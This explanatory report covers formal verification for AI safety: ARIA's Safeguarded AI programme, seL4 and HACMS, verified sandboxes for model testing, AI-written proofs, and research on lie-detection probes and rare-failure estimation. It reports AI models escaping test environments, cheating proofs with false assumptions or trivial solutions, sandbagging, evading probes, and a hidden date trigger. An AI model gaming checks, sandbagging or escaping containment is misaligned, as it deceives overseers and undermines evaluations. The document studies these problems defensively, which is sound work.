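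Steve Omohundro, one of the framework's 17 authors, replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in the comments on the online forum LessWrong. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces in everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. He added that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify existing ones.

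Another commenter doubted the argument from physics. Engineers use different approximations for glass fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and they choose them with the help of experiments. Nobody has derived the freezing of water from fundamental physics without such help. The objection seems right for biology, since knowing the laws that govern atoms doesn't give anyone a usable model of an immune system. Omohundro's point about design is stronger. Engineers can build a battery controller with sensors, limits and a simple structure that suit a proof, but nobody can redesign the human body this way.

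The framework can also deal with missing data by using ranges in the world model that are deliberately too wide, as the battery model did with "at most 9%". Nobody would need the position of every molecule in the battery. This works only when the ranges are narrow enough to leave a useful guarantee. For the effect of a new virus on a human population, they would probably include anything from no deaths to millions.

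Dickson says the framework's supporters hope for failure rates of zero, which he contrasts with engineers' estimates. This is a little unfair, because the framework explicitly allows limits such as 0.1%. A commenter on his paper also thought he had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one, and gave the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a proof is much more realistic, because the specification can be a list of forbidden sequences and nobody has to simulate a patient. It would not protect against a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list.

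Dalrymple's plan limited its early demonstrations to problems that scientists already understood in principle, that engineers could measure well enough, and that small errors in the starting data would not make unpredictable. Balancing an electricity grid might qualify, but predicting the harm from an unknown virus would not. These limits made the plan more sensible than its critics suggested. But a successful demonstration on the grid would not have shown whether the method could ever deal with biological weapons or manipulation, which are among the dangers that worry governments most.

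### Proving that a program harms nobody else

Specifications can also omit things that matter even when everything involved is software. One of the LessWrong commenters imagined a program that exchanges ordinary messages with an old database server on the internet and, by bad luck or design, sends a sequence that triggers an undiscovered bug. A programmer can prove that the program does what it should, but to prove that it never damages any other system, someone would first have to write down every way every other system can fail.

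Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of them, so that one may catch what another misses. This would help with disagreements about how to define harm, but would do little about a bug that appears in none of the specifications.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental as well as practical limits, partly because even simplified versions of verifying one's own meaning are NP-complete. Like the Reluplex result, this one concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out proofs about systems designed to be easy to verify.

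Omohundro said that his aim was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. Under his approach to the database problem, engineers would prove that the database server withstands any message, whoever sends it, so nobody would have to prove that every AI model is harmless. The specification would describe one server rather than the entire internet.

This aim is much more practical but narrower. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that a hidden AI was potentially a huge problem. He also wanted society's institutions to resist manipulation, and proving that they do would again require a model of people. Like Omohundro, ARIA has since moved towards protecting the targets of an attack.

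### The plan of 2024

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Each of its three technical areas was meant to challenge a reason for thinking that the framework would never work.

| Technical area | Doubt it was to challenge | What it was to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools with which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications |
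| Machine learning | AI with such proofs could not compete economically | A trained controller that has proven limits on risk and outperforms uncertified ones, at least in simulation |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation running one in practice |

Dalrymple's larger political aim was to make restraint in AI development worthwhile. In a simplified model, he treated the development of advanced AI as a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate by holding back and using the AI only with quantitative guarantees. He thought people expected this approach to need 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI, and no player would want to cooperate on those terms. If a successful programme changed these expectations to 13 years and 6%, each player would do best to cooperate as long as the others did too.

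The programme was meant to have a different role from UK AISI's. Dalrymple expected AISI's technical work to inform policy very directly, while ARIA's research might open new options in three to ten years. He also planned to contribute to AISI's thinking about safety cases for systems with guarantees.

ARIA chose 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together. Category theory is useful here because a world model often has to combine separate models. Dalrymple's example was a lockdown, which belongs in a model of an epidemic but also changes the demand for electricity. A good theory would let researchers join the two models without rebuilding either, and would show which guarantees still hold afterward. By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active and seven as closed.

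Some early work on applications was much more practical. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

### Why ARIA changed course

The machine-learning area was to receive £18 million, almost a third of the budget. ARIA (2025) first offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote proposals. It then invited organisations prepared to run the entire research agenda to apply for a single grant by 1 October 2025.

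No organisation received the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer asked why they didn't just stop the process, which Dalrymple hadn't realised he could do.

His reason was that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. He had wanted a dedicated team to teach AI models to write world models and find proofs, but he now thought that companies would soon produce models with many of these abilities anyway, and that ARIA could do more good by building better tools for those models to use.

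This argument is convincing for writing formal models and searching for proofs, but less so for comparing certified and uncertified controllers. A more capable chatbot might help carry out that comparison, but its existence doesn't show which controller would do better. Whether AI with proofs can compete economically is therefore about as uncertain as it was in 2024.

ARIA next dropped its planned second round of applications in physical systems such as power grids, though existing projects could finish. Its *Safeguarded AI* page gives a further reason. ARIA had hoped that companies might not release high-risk AI models openly, but that hope proved wrong. A gatekeeper protects the public only from systems that run behind it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one.

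Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework who had worked on the programme since before its launch, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026 Ammann gave two reasons for the change in a new plan, which kept the old title, *Safeguarded AI*. AI had progressed faster than the original plan assumed, so ARIA had moved the £18 million to developing tools. International agreement on a gatekeeper workflow in time to matter had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

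The second reason is more serious for the original idea. ARIA could respond to faster progress by using other people's models for some of the work. But Dalrymple's political argument depended on enough players agreeing to hold back, and a better proof checker would not help bring that about.

### Tools for fleets of AI agents

The programme now has two areas, tooling and applications, and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann notes that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it, so she wants large numbers of agents to write proofs along with the software, using free tools that ARIA will fund.

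Existing proof software suits people who work on a few text files at a time. Ammann proposes something closer to a database, where thousands of agents would try different routes to a proof in parallel and the system would keep both failed and successful attempts. It would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, so every theorem in the database would be correct if the checker and its basic assumptions were sound. When an agent's change conflicted with somebody else's, the system would identify the requirement the change had broken.

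If machines write and check the proofs, human mistakes will matter most in the specifications and assumptions. Part of the tooling work is therefore to help people audit these, for example by searching for odd cases that satisfy a specification but nobody would want. In the battery example, such a tool might prompt the engineer to consider what happens if the fan wears out. Formal-methods researchers could contribute a lot to this work without knowing much about how language models work.

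Another part, which may be especially useful to a government, concerns trust between organisations. If a company gives a regulator a valid proof about a piece of software, the regulator still has to know that the company is running that exact software. The company may also want to keep the code secret. Ammann suggests building on cryptographic methods for showing that a statement is true without revealing the details behind it.

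### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened a £20 million call for proposals on 20 May 2026. It chose cybersecurity partly because the need is urgent and partly because the requirements are easier to write down. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the text of the call, argues that attackers win by getting code to do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can specify what the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no unintended behaviour to exploit. Such proofs have traditionally been expensive, and ARIA is betting that AI will make them cheap.

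One of ARIA's examples is the software that manages access to a private network, deciding which devices may connect and which others each may reach. The requirement might be that an unauthorised device never receives the address or key of any other device, even if an attacker already controls one legitimate laptop. This is still hard to prove, but a programmer can state it exactly, whereas nobody can exactly define "useful help with building a weapon".

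The call also covers the software and hardware that run AI models for customers. Proofs might show that one customer can't read another's prompts, or that an intruder can't copy the model's weights. Better protection of the weights might make companies more willing to give outside testers white-box access, although ARIA does not list this among its aims.

ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify software. A separate "red team" would try to break it. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for learning from the results and choosing a new target.

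The red team exists because, as ARIA acknowledges, a specification may be incomplete and its assumptions may fail in practice. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can rerun the checks and look for omissions. However, a week is a short time for an attack. ARIA also expected the red team to handle three to five systems at a time, and it has since funded more projects than that.

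By October 2026, ARIA had announced eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight awards at the lowest advertised amount would use up the whole £20 million and leave nothing for the red team, so either some awards are smaller than planned or the budget has grown. The call remains open to new blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave 31 October as a cut-off for proposals, and in early December ARIA said it would soon confirm the dates of the next round. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of further projects.

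Even complete success would leave many attacks possible. ARIA's argument applies to what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or go through the software supply chain. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra's attack in UK AISI's test falls outside this definition. Proofs that a program meets its specification would still help if open-source maintainers required one for every change, because a proof checker would reject code that violated the specification, however persuasive the contributor was.

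### What the programme no longer sets out to show

Dalrymple planned to demonstrate that a gatekeeper could make a powerful AI system safe to use in many valuable applications. ARIA no longer has a funded area for training AI controllers that meet proven limits on risk, and it has cancelled the funding round for using such controllers in physical systems. It also no longer aims to persuade the world that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

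The programme now treats advanced AI mainly as a tool for writing proofs and a source of attacks. A proof about Android code would hold no matter which model attacked the code. A proof about a container for AI agents could establish limits on what an agent can reach, but wouldn't show what the agent would do if it got out. Neither proof would help UK AISI establish whether a new model sandbags or behaves well only when it suspects a test.

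The programme still depends partly on the good behaviour of the AI models that help write its specifications. Ammann lists as open questions how much the programme can gain from AI models that may not be reliable or aligned, and whether to assume the best models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

The new plan still includes physical systems, such as controllers for power grids and medical devices, as later targets, and the theory projects still work on ways to model them. ARIA may open another call for applications in 2027, depending on how quickly the tools improve.

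## seL4, HACMS and verified software around an AI system

Long before ARIA's programme, two government-funded projects showed that people could prove useful properties of real software, and how much work this took. One, in Australia, produced the seL4 operating-system kernel. The other, DARPA's HACMS programme, put seL4 and other verified software into vehicles and had professional hackers attack the vehicles. Neither project concerned AI, but testers run AI models on ordinary software, and a fault in it can spoil a test or let a model access things it shouldn't.

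### A kernel and its proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first full proof of a general-purpose kernel. Most of them worked at NICTA, a research organisation funded by the Australian government, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW).

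The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Its proof has 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C, so even counting only the 11 person-years, each person verified about three lines per working day. Later sources give totals of up to 27 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof, partly because they count different work and partly because the proof has grown.

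The main theorem is that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows. The specification describes what each request to the kernel should achieve, while the code describes how. The researchers defined a relation $R$ between states of the specification, written $\sigma$, and states of the code, written $s$. They then proved that every step of the code matches a permitted step of the specification:

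$$R(\sigma,s)\ \text{and}\ s\to s'\quad\Rightarrow\quad \exists\,\sigma':\ \sigma\to\sigma'\ \text{and}\ R(\sigma',s').$$

Suppose, as a much simplified example, that the specification treats a program's permissions as a set and the code stores them in a list. To revoke a permission, the code finds where it first appears, copies the last entry over it and shortens the list by one. If the list is (read, write, read), revoking "read" leaves (read, write), and the program can still read. The code therefore matches the specification only if the list never contains duplicates, and somebody has to prove that no other code in the kernel creates a duplicate.

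Programmers call such a condition an invariant. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them, which took 80% of the effort in the larger of the two stages of the proof. Invariants also add work when the code changes. Adding a request that combined several existing ones took a day to program and less than a week to verify again. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

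The proof of the C code exposed 144 defects, after student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but even simple mistakes could often crash the kernel or create a security hole.

The theorem holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they attack it, so it would also hold for an AI agent. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were all correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later extended the proof to the compiled kernel, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. It also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules and limits the flow of information.

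### What the hackers could and could not do

DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme from 2012 to 2017. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the programme assumed remote attackers who knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. At the start, a red team had six weeks with the vehicles' original software and learned to disconnect a flying quadcopter from its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of the aircraft.

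The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out many memory errors. They proved that the aircraft ignores any message without valid credentials. After another six weeks, the red team had found no way in.

For the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two partitions, one for critical software and one for Linux and an unverified camera program. They set up Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, in a similar way. This time they gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The attackers could destroy the camera program, but in six weeks they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

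Nora Ammann of ARIA, writing in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, cites HACMS as flight software that expert red teams could not break. That is fair to the partition test, but it leaves out what the red team found later. Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), the red team's own final report, praises an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" and then lists three kinds of weakness that remained:

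- Some specifications did not express what people wanted. One aircraft could leave the area that its software was supposed to keep it in, and attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the model of its braking was poor.
- Communications had vulnerabilities, which was no surprise because DARPA had left much of communications security out of the programme.
- People who weren't experts in the verification tools misunderstood what the tools guaranteed, and could build an insecure system while believing it was safe.

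The braking fault shows how a vehicle can crash despite a correct proof. A vehicle with speed $v$ and constant deceleration $a$ stops after a distance of $v^2/(2a)$. Suppose $a$ is 5 metres per second squared in the model but only 3 on gravel. At 10 metres per second, the stopping distance is 10 metres in the model and almost 17 on gravel. A valid proof that the vehicle always starts braking 10 metres before an obstacle would therefore not prevent a collision.

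### A laboratory for testing AI models

In several tests in 2026, AI models reached systems outside their test environment. The sandbox is therefore an obvious thing to verify, and ARIA names the infrastructure for AI training and testing as a possible target for its verified-software projects. Fisher and colleagues advise choosing the small parts on which the security of the rest depends, as they did when they put Linux in a partition, rather than trying to verify everything. In a laboratory that tests models, four such parts stand out.

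| Part | Requirement to prove | Fault the proof would exclude | Fault it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A program in one partition can't read or change another's memory | A memory error that lets the program out | An operator who connects the partition to a shared folder |
| Network filter | Data goes only to addresses on an approved list | A malformed message that slips past the check | An approved address that passes requests on to the internet |
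| Storage of weights | Only approved programs can read the weights | A bug that skips the permission check | A stolen administrator password |
| Test harness, the software that runs and scores the test | The model can't change its own log or score | An answer crafted to overwrite the score | A scoring rule that accepts a wrong answer |

Everything in the last column either satisfies the proved requirement or breaks one of the proof's assumptions. The router mistake in UK AISI's Zero Energy range was of this kind, because a verified router would still have enforced the wrong settings. HACMS did not address such faults. Fisher and colleagues considered only errors in the code and treated configuration, weak passwords and untrustworthy users as separate problems.

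Formal methods can still help with configuration if somebody proves something about the actual settings. Draw an arrow from one machine to another whenever the settings allow the first to send data to the second. To show that the agent's machine $A$ can't send anything to the internet $I$, it is enough to find a set of machines $S$ for which

$$A\in S,\qquad I\notin S,\qquad\text{every arrow that starts in }S\text{ ends in }S.$$

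Whatever leaves $A$ then stays inside $S$. The set is a certificate that a small program can recheck after every change of settings. Suppose the agent may download software from an internal server, and that server may contact the internet. Then $S$ has to include the server, and therefore the internet, so no valid set exists and the operator gets a warning before the test begins. The check can miss a route out if an arrow is missing, for instance because nobody knew that the server forwards requests, so a person who knows the laboratory has to review the list of arrows.

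The CompCert compiler gives some idea of what verification achieves and where faults remain. Its developer proved that it translates programs correctly. According to Fisher and colleagues, the programming-language researcher John Regehr tested a number of C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. CompCert had a few, in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. In the verified middle part, where every other compiler had bugs, he found none after about six years of processor time. A verified laboratory would probably show the same pattern, with few faults in the proved code and most in the unproved code and the assumptions behind the proof.

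Protecting the weights requires a theorem about what a program can learn. Containing an agent requires a different theorem, mostly about what a program can change or contact, and neither implies the other. The seL4 researchers needed a separate proof about information flow, and even that proof does not cover leaks through timing.

### AI as a writer of proofs

The cost of seL4 explains why so little software has been formally verified. Expertise was also scarce, and Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts. Language models have begun to lower the cost and ease the shortage of expertise.

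Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean, with proofs that the programs met the specifications. Dafny and Verus find many of the smaller proof steps automatically, while Lean usually needs more of the proof spelled out. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best scores by a single model were 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. Most of the tasks involved one short function.

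Researchers have since tried harder problems. *AlgoVeri* uses classical algorithms, such as ones that search networks of connected points. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) requires whole software projects, where changing one file can break proofs in several others. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) sets an easier kind of task, in which the AI only has to prove a statement about an existing program.

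| Test | Date | What the AI had to write | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | September 2025 | A short program and its proof | 68% in Dafny, 31% in Verus, 18% in Lean |
| *AlgoVeri* (2026) | February 2026 | A classical algorithm and its proof | 43% in Dafny, 25% in Verus, 12% in Lean |
| Ye and colleagues | August 2026 | A whole project in Lean and all its proofs | 27 of 43 projects |
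| *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* | October 2026 | Proofs about existing projects in Lean | 100 of 100 statements |

The tasks in the table differ too much to show a trend. A fairer comparison comes from a set of 782 existing Dafny programs that needed proofs. The best model proved 68% of them in June 2024 and 89% about a year later. The perfect score in the last row comes from a study that tested only 100 statements from a set of 500. That score also depended heavily on the software around the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol proved all 100 statements with one agent program but only 67 with another.

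Ye and colleagues tested models on 43 projects, ten of which no model solved. The failures were concentrated in requirements that involved several parts of a project at once, such as the rules of a communication protocol. The models tended to work on each requirement separately instead of first proving general facts they could reuse. Much of the work on seL4 consisted of proving such facts.

The largest working system with an AI-written proof appears to be xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used in teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, with Claude Code writing the proofs. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is less than seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proof of seL4. Their proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of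 the kernel, but a proof checker checks it automatically, so no person has to read it all.

The two projects are not equivalent. xv6 is simpler, the researchers could build on tools and a hardware model that didn't exist in 2009, and the 102 days exclude the cost of running the AI. In some ways, though, their task was harder. Several processors can run xv6 at once, and its developers did not write it with proof in mind. Fisher and colleagues had warned against trying to verify such code. The proof also covers the compiled program and the start-up code, which the seL4 researchers had to assume were correct in 2009. It exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the official model of the processor.

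The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers unverified sandboxed programs, which can't damage the kernel or change files they have no access to. But it does not guarantee that the system will ever respond, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 and typing the command easily rules this out. They have also not yet proved that one program can't read another's data, so the result would be a better starting point for a sandbox than for a store of model weights.

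The researchers designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications themselves, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper.

### Proving the wrong thing

When a machine can write and check a proof, the specification becomes the part that people have to get right. One of the requirements in Ye and colleagues' test concerns a simple bank. If account $i$ does not yet exist in ledger $\ell$, then it should have a balance of zero after somebody creates it:

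$$\neg\,\text{exists}(i,\ell)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{balance}\bigl(i,\ \text{create}(i,\ell)\bigr)=0.$$

A program that deletes every other account whenever it opens a new one would satisfy this requirement, and an AI could correctly prove that it does. The specification needs a second requirement to exclude that program, namely that the balances of all other accounts stay the same. A third would have to cover attempts to create an account that already exists.

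A human programmer would not delete the other accounts, because programmers know what a bank is for. An AI working only from the formula might do it if that made the proof easier. In Bursuc and colleagues' test, models did give trivial solutions where the specifications were weak. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful answers, they judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So roughly a quarter of the sampled successes proved something other than the intended property. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) later reused only three of the benchmark's Lean collections, with 423 tasks, and left out the others because of their specifications.

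Specifications can also omit a quality that people take for granted. The AI system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers converted these solutions to Python and ran the usual tests, only six passed. Two used too much memory and 44 were too slow. The conversion may explain some of the slowness, but the specifications did not require speed.

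Even an elegant theorem may say less than it seems to. Ammann's letter in SoTA Letters describes how AI helped to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, in Lean and to prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x))=x.$$

A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. More seriously, the theorem by itself covers only files that the library compressed. An attacker would build a file without the library to confuse the decompressor.

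A proof can also be worthless because someone has added a false assumption, from which anything follows. Proof languages have commands that let a programmer assume a statement or leave a gap for later, and AI models have used these commands to cheat. Bursuc and colleagues scanned the models' answers for such commands, and Ye and colleagues accept only proofs that rest on a fixed list of assumptions. An agency that receives a proof from a company should check the assumptions as well as the theorem.

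Software can help review specifications. Ye and colleagues let the AI prove that a requirement was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program broke it, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method finds requirements that are too strong, but it can't find the bank's problem, because a requirement that is too weak is easy to satisfy. ARIA's planned search for unwanted cases would be more useful there.

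Klein and colleagues argue that seL4's specification is easier to examine than its C code, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the length when both are written in the same notation. This was their answer to the objection that a proof only moves bugs from the code to the specification. The same reasoning supports verifying the software in a test laboratory. Staff could review a few pages on what a model may contact, but they could never review all the software that enforces those rules. They would have to do much of this review themselves, since it takes someone who runs the tests to know what counts as an escape.

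### Australia's experts and Australia's institute

Australia has unusual experience in writing specifications for real systems. The Trustworthy Systems group still works at UNSW, which lists the Australian National University, the University of Melbourne, the verification company Proofcraft, DARPA and Britain's NCSC among the group's partners.

Australian government support has been less steady. NICTA became part of CSIRO, the national science agency, under the name Data61. In 2021 CSIRO decided to stop supporting the seL4 team, and the group carried on at the university.

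The government has since set up Australia's AI Safety Institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute analyses and tests new models, helps regulators respond to harms, and represents Australia's interests in international work on AI safety. Its listed research aims are to study how advanced systems behave in complex settings or alongside other AI agents, how risks change as these systems interact with people and organisations, and how better measurement could detect new risks. The list does not include formal verification. The institute's named technical partners are CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. Its public description does not include a budget.

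Recruitment has followed the same pattern. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a head of research and testing, it asked for experience in empirical research on frontier models, listing interpretability as one example. It did not mention formal methods, but it accepted backgrounds in cybersecurity research and systems engineering, so a verification specialist with the right AI experience might have qualified.

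These priorities are mostly sensible. A new institute has to tell ministers and regulators what the latest models can do, and it can't learn that from a proof about a kernel. The neglected opportunity is to use verified software in the institute's own equipment. Australia has contributed to joint international exercises that tested AI agents for risks such as data leaks and fraud, and an agent that might leak data needs a secure place to run. The institute could commission a verified sandbox or network filter from Australian specialists without changing its research aims, and other countries' institutes could use it too.

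## The Alignment Project and the open mathematical problems

Australia's AI Safety Institute helps fund mathematical work on AI through the Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI launched in July 2025 for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. The Australian institute does not list formal verification among its own research aims. Much of the funded work is at too early a stage for evaluators to use, but it matters to governments because some of it concerns failures that behavioural tests are bad at finding, such as those too rare to appear in a sample.

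### Sixty grants

The programme started with £15 million. By February 2026 new funders had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Canada's AI safety institute as partners. Some of these companies build the models that the research is supposed to make safer. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are funded, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

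More than 800 teams applied in the first round. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one applicant in 13. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams also get computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers. The UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the winners come from eight countries, and it promised a second round for summer 2026. That round has not happened. UK AISI has closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

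UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad goals for the research agenda. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and the other is to build systems that don't attempt them. The agenda is organised by academic discipline, roughly from theory to experiment, and includes learning theory, probability and interpretability. The funded projects also draw on economics and cognitive science.

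Three of the grants give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language that people can read.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives. One of their questions is what changes when a designer can make an AI system forget things, which nobody can do to a human employee.
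- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They want to make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions a network will settle on.

The institute also wanted people from outside the field. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, invited experts in complexity theory, the mathematics of learning and software verification, including those who had never worked on AI safety. His invitation, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), was a message to users of the proof software Lean.

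### Will a lie detector work on a stronger model?

UK AISI's blind test of sandbagging used models that its own partners had built, so someone always knew which models were sandbagging. Nobody will know this about a new commercial model, so UK AISI's *Interpretability*, the programme's list of problems in that field, includes the question of whether lie detectors that work on weaker models also work on more capable ones.

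A linear probe is fitted to one model's activations, so a tester can't simply copy it to another. The method for building it might carry over, including the kind of training examples, the choice of layer and the way of setting the threshold. Researchers could apply one method to a family of open-weight models of increasing size and measure how many lies each probe detected at a fixed rate of false alarms. A steady detection rate would be mildly encouraging. But to measure it, researchers have to know which answers are lies, and that becomes harder as the models' knowledge starts to exceed that of the people testing them.

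Researchers would have more reason to trust the recipe if all capable models had to use the same internal mechanism to deceive. UK AISI lists whether they do as an open question. It also asks whether researchers can separate an intention to deceive from a model's sense of what is true, and whether a probe meant to read the model's own beliefs might instead be reading its beliefs about what the user believes. A model that corrects a mistaken user has to represent what the user believes, even though it isn't deceiving anyone.

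Developers may also make a lie-detection probe less reliable by training a model on its results. If a company rewards a model for answers that the probe classifies as honest, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the probe misses. The same thing can happen by accident if the probe's results leak into the training data.

Some of the questions are closer to what testers need now. Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, which put the model in an artificial state. UK AISI would like more work on rewriting the prompt instead, until the components that track suspicion become inactive. Testers could then use an ordinary piece of text without directly changing the model's activations. The institute also asks whether steering could make a sandbagging model show its full ability. It does not yet consider any method of intervening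 in a running model reliable enough to be a central technique.

### Estimating a failure too rare to see

Suppose a model produces a disastrous output once in every billion uses. The chance that a million independent tests will show it even once is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If people then use the model a billion times, the expected number of disasters is one.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, studied this problem with Gabriel Wu in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They chose the simplest version they could. As ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains, a small transformer reads a text and always outputs the token with the highest score. The researchers fix a precise probability distribution over the input texts, pick a token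 that the model almost never outputs, and try to estimate how often the model outputs it.

They compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, $q$, that makes the rare output more common, and corrects for this afterwards. If $p$ is the original distribution, $A$ is the set of inputs that lead to the rare output, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the sampled inputs, the estimate is

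$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_i\in A]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $\mathbf 1[x_i\in A]$ is 1 if the rare output appeared and 0 otherwise. Suppose the output appears only when three positions in the text hold three particular tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The true probability is then one in a billion. If the researchers give each of those tokens a probability of one half instead, about 125 of 1,000 samples will trigger the output. Each of these counts for only $(0.001/0.5)^3$, or eight in a billion, so the estimate comes to about one in a billion, typically within 8% or so. A thousand runs have done the work of many billions.

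This works only because the researchers knew which tokens to make more common. If the model also reacted to a second trigger that their search had missed, the estimate would usually leave it out and be too low.

Activation extrapolation estimates how often the rare token would appear without having to find such an input. The researchers run the model on ordinary texts, record how far the rare token's score falls short of the winning score, and fit a curve to these shortfalls. They then use the curve to estimate how often the shortfall would reach zero. If the shortfall follows a bell curve with a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 1, the rare token will come first about once in a billion texts. The method's weakness is that the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no data. With a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the estimate would be about 25 times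 higher.

Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and importance sampling did better. The networks had only one to four layers, and the event was a single token. The researchers had also specified the input distribution exactly, which nobody can do for future messages to a chatbot. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* still lists better methods for this benchmark as an open problem.

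In *Low probability estimation*, a talk a year later, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a dangerous rare failure in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The failure is very rare in today's tests but would be constant in 2032. A tester who thought of changing the date would find it, but the trigger could as easily be a long password, which no search over inputs is likely to guess. Hilton therefore considers methods that examine the model's internals more promising than black-box ones. He also concedes that an estimator doesn't solve the separate problem of defining the catastrophe. The same problem stops anyone from proving that a model gives no useful help with a weapon.

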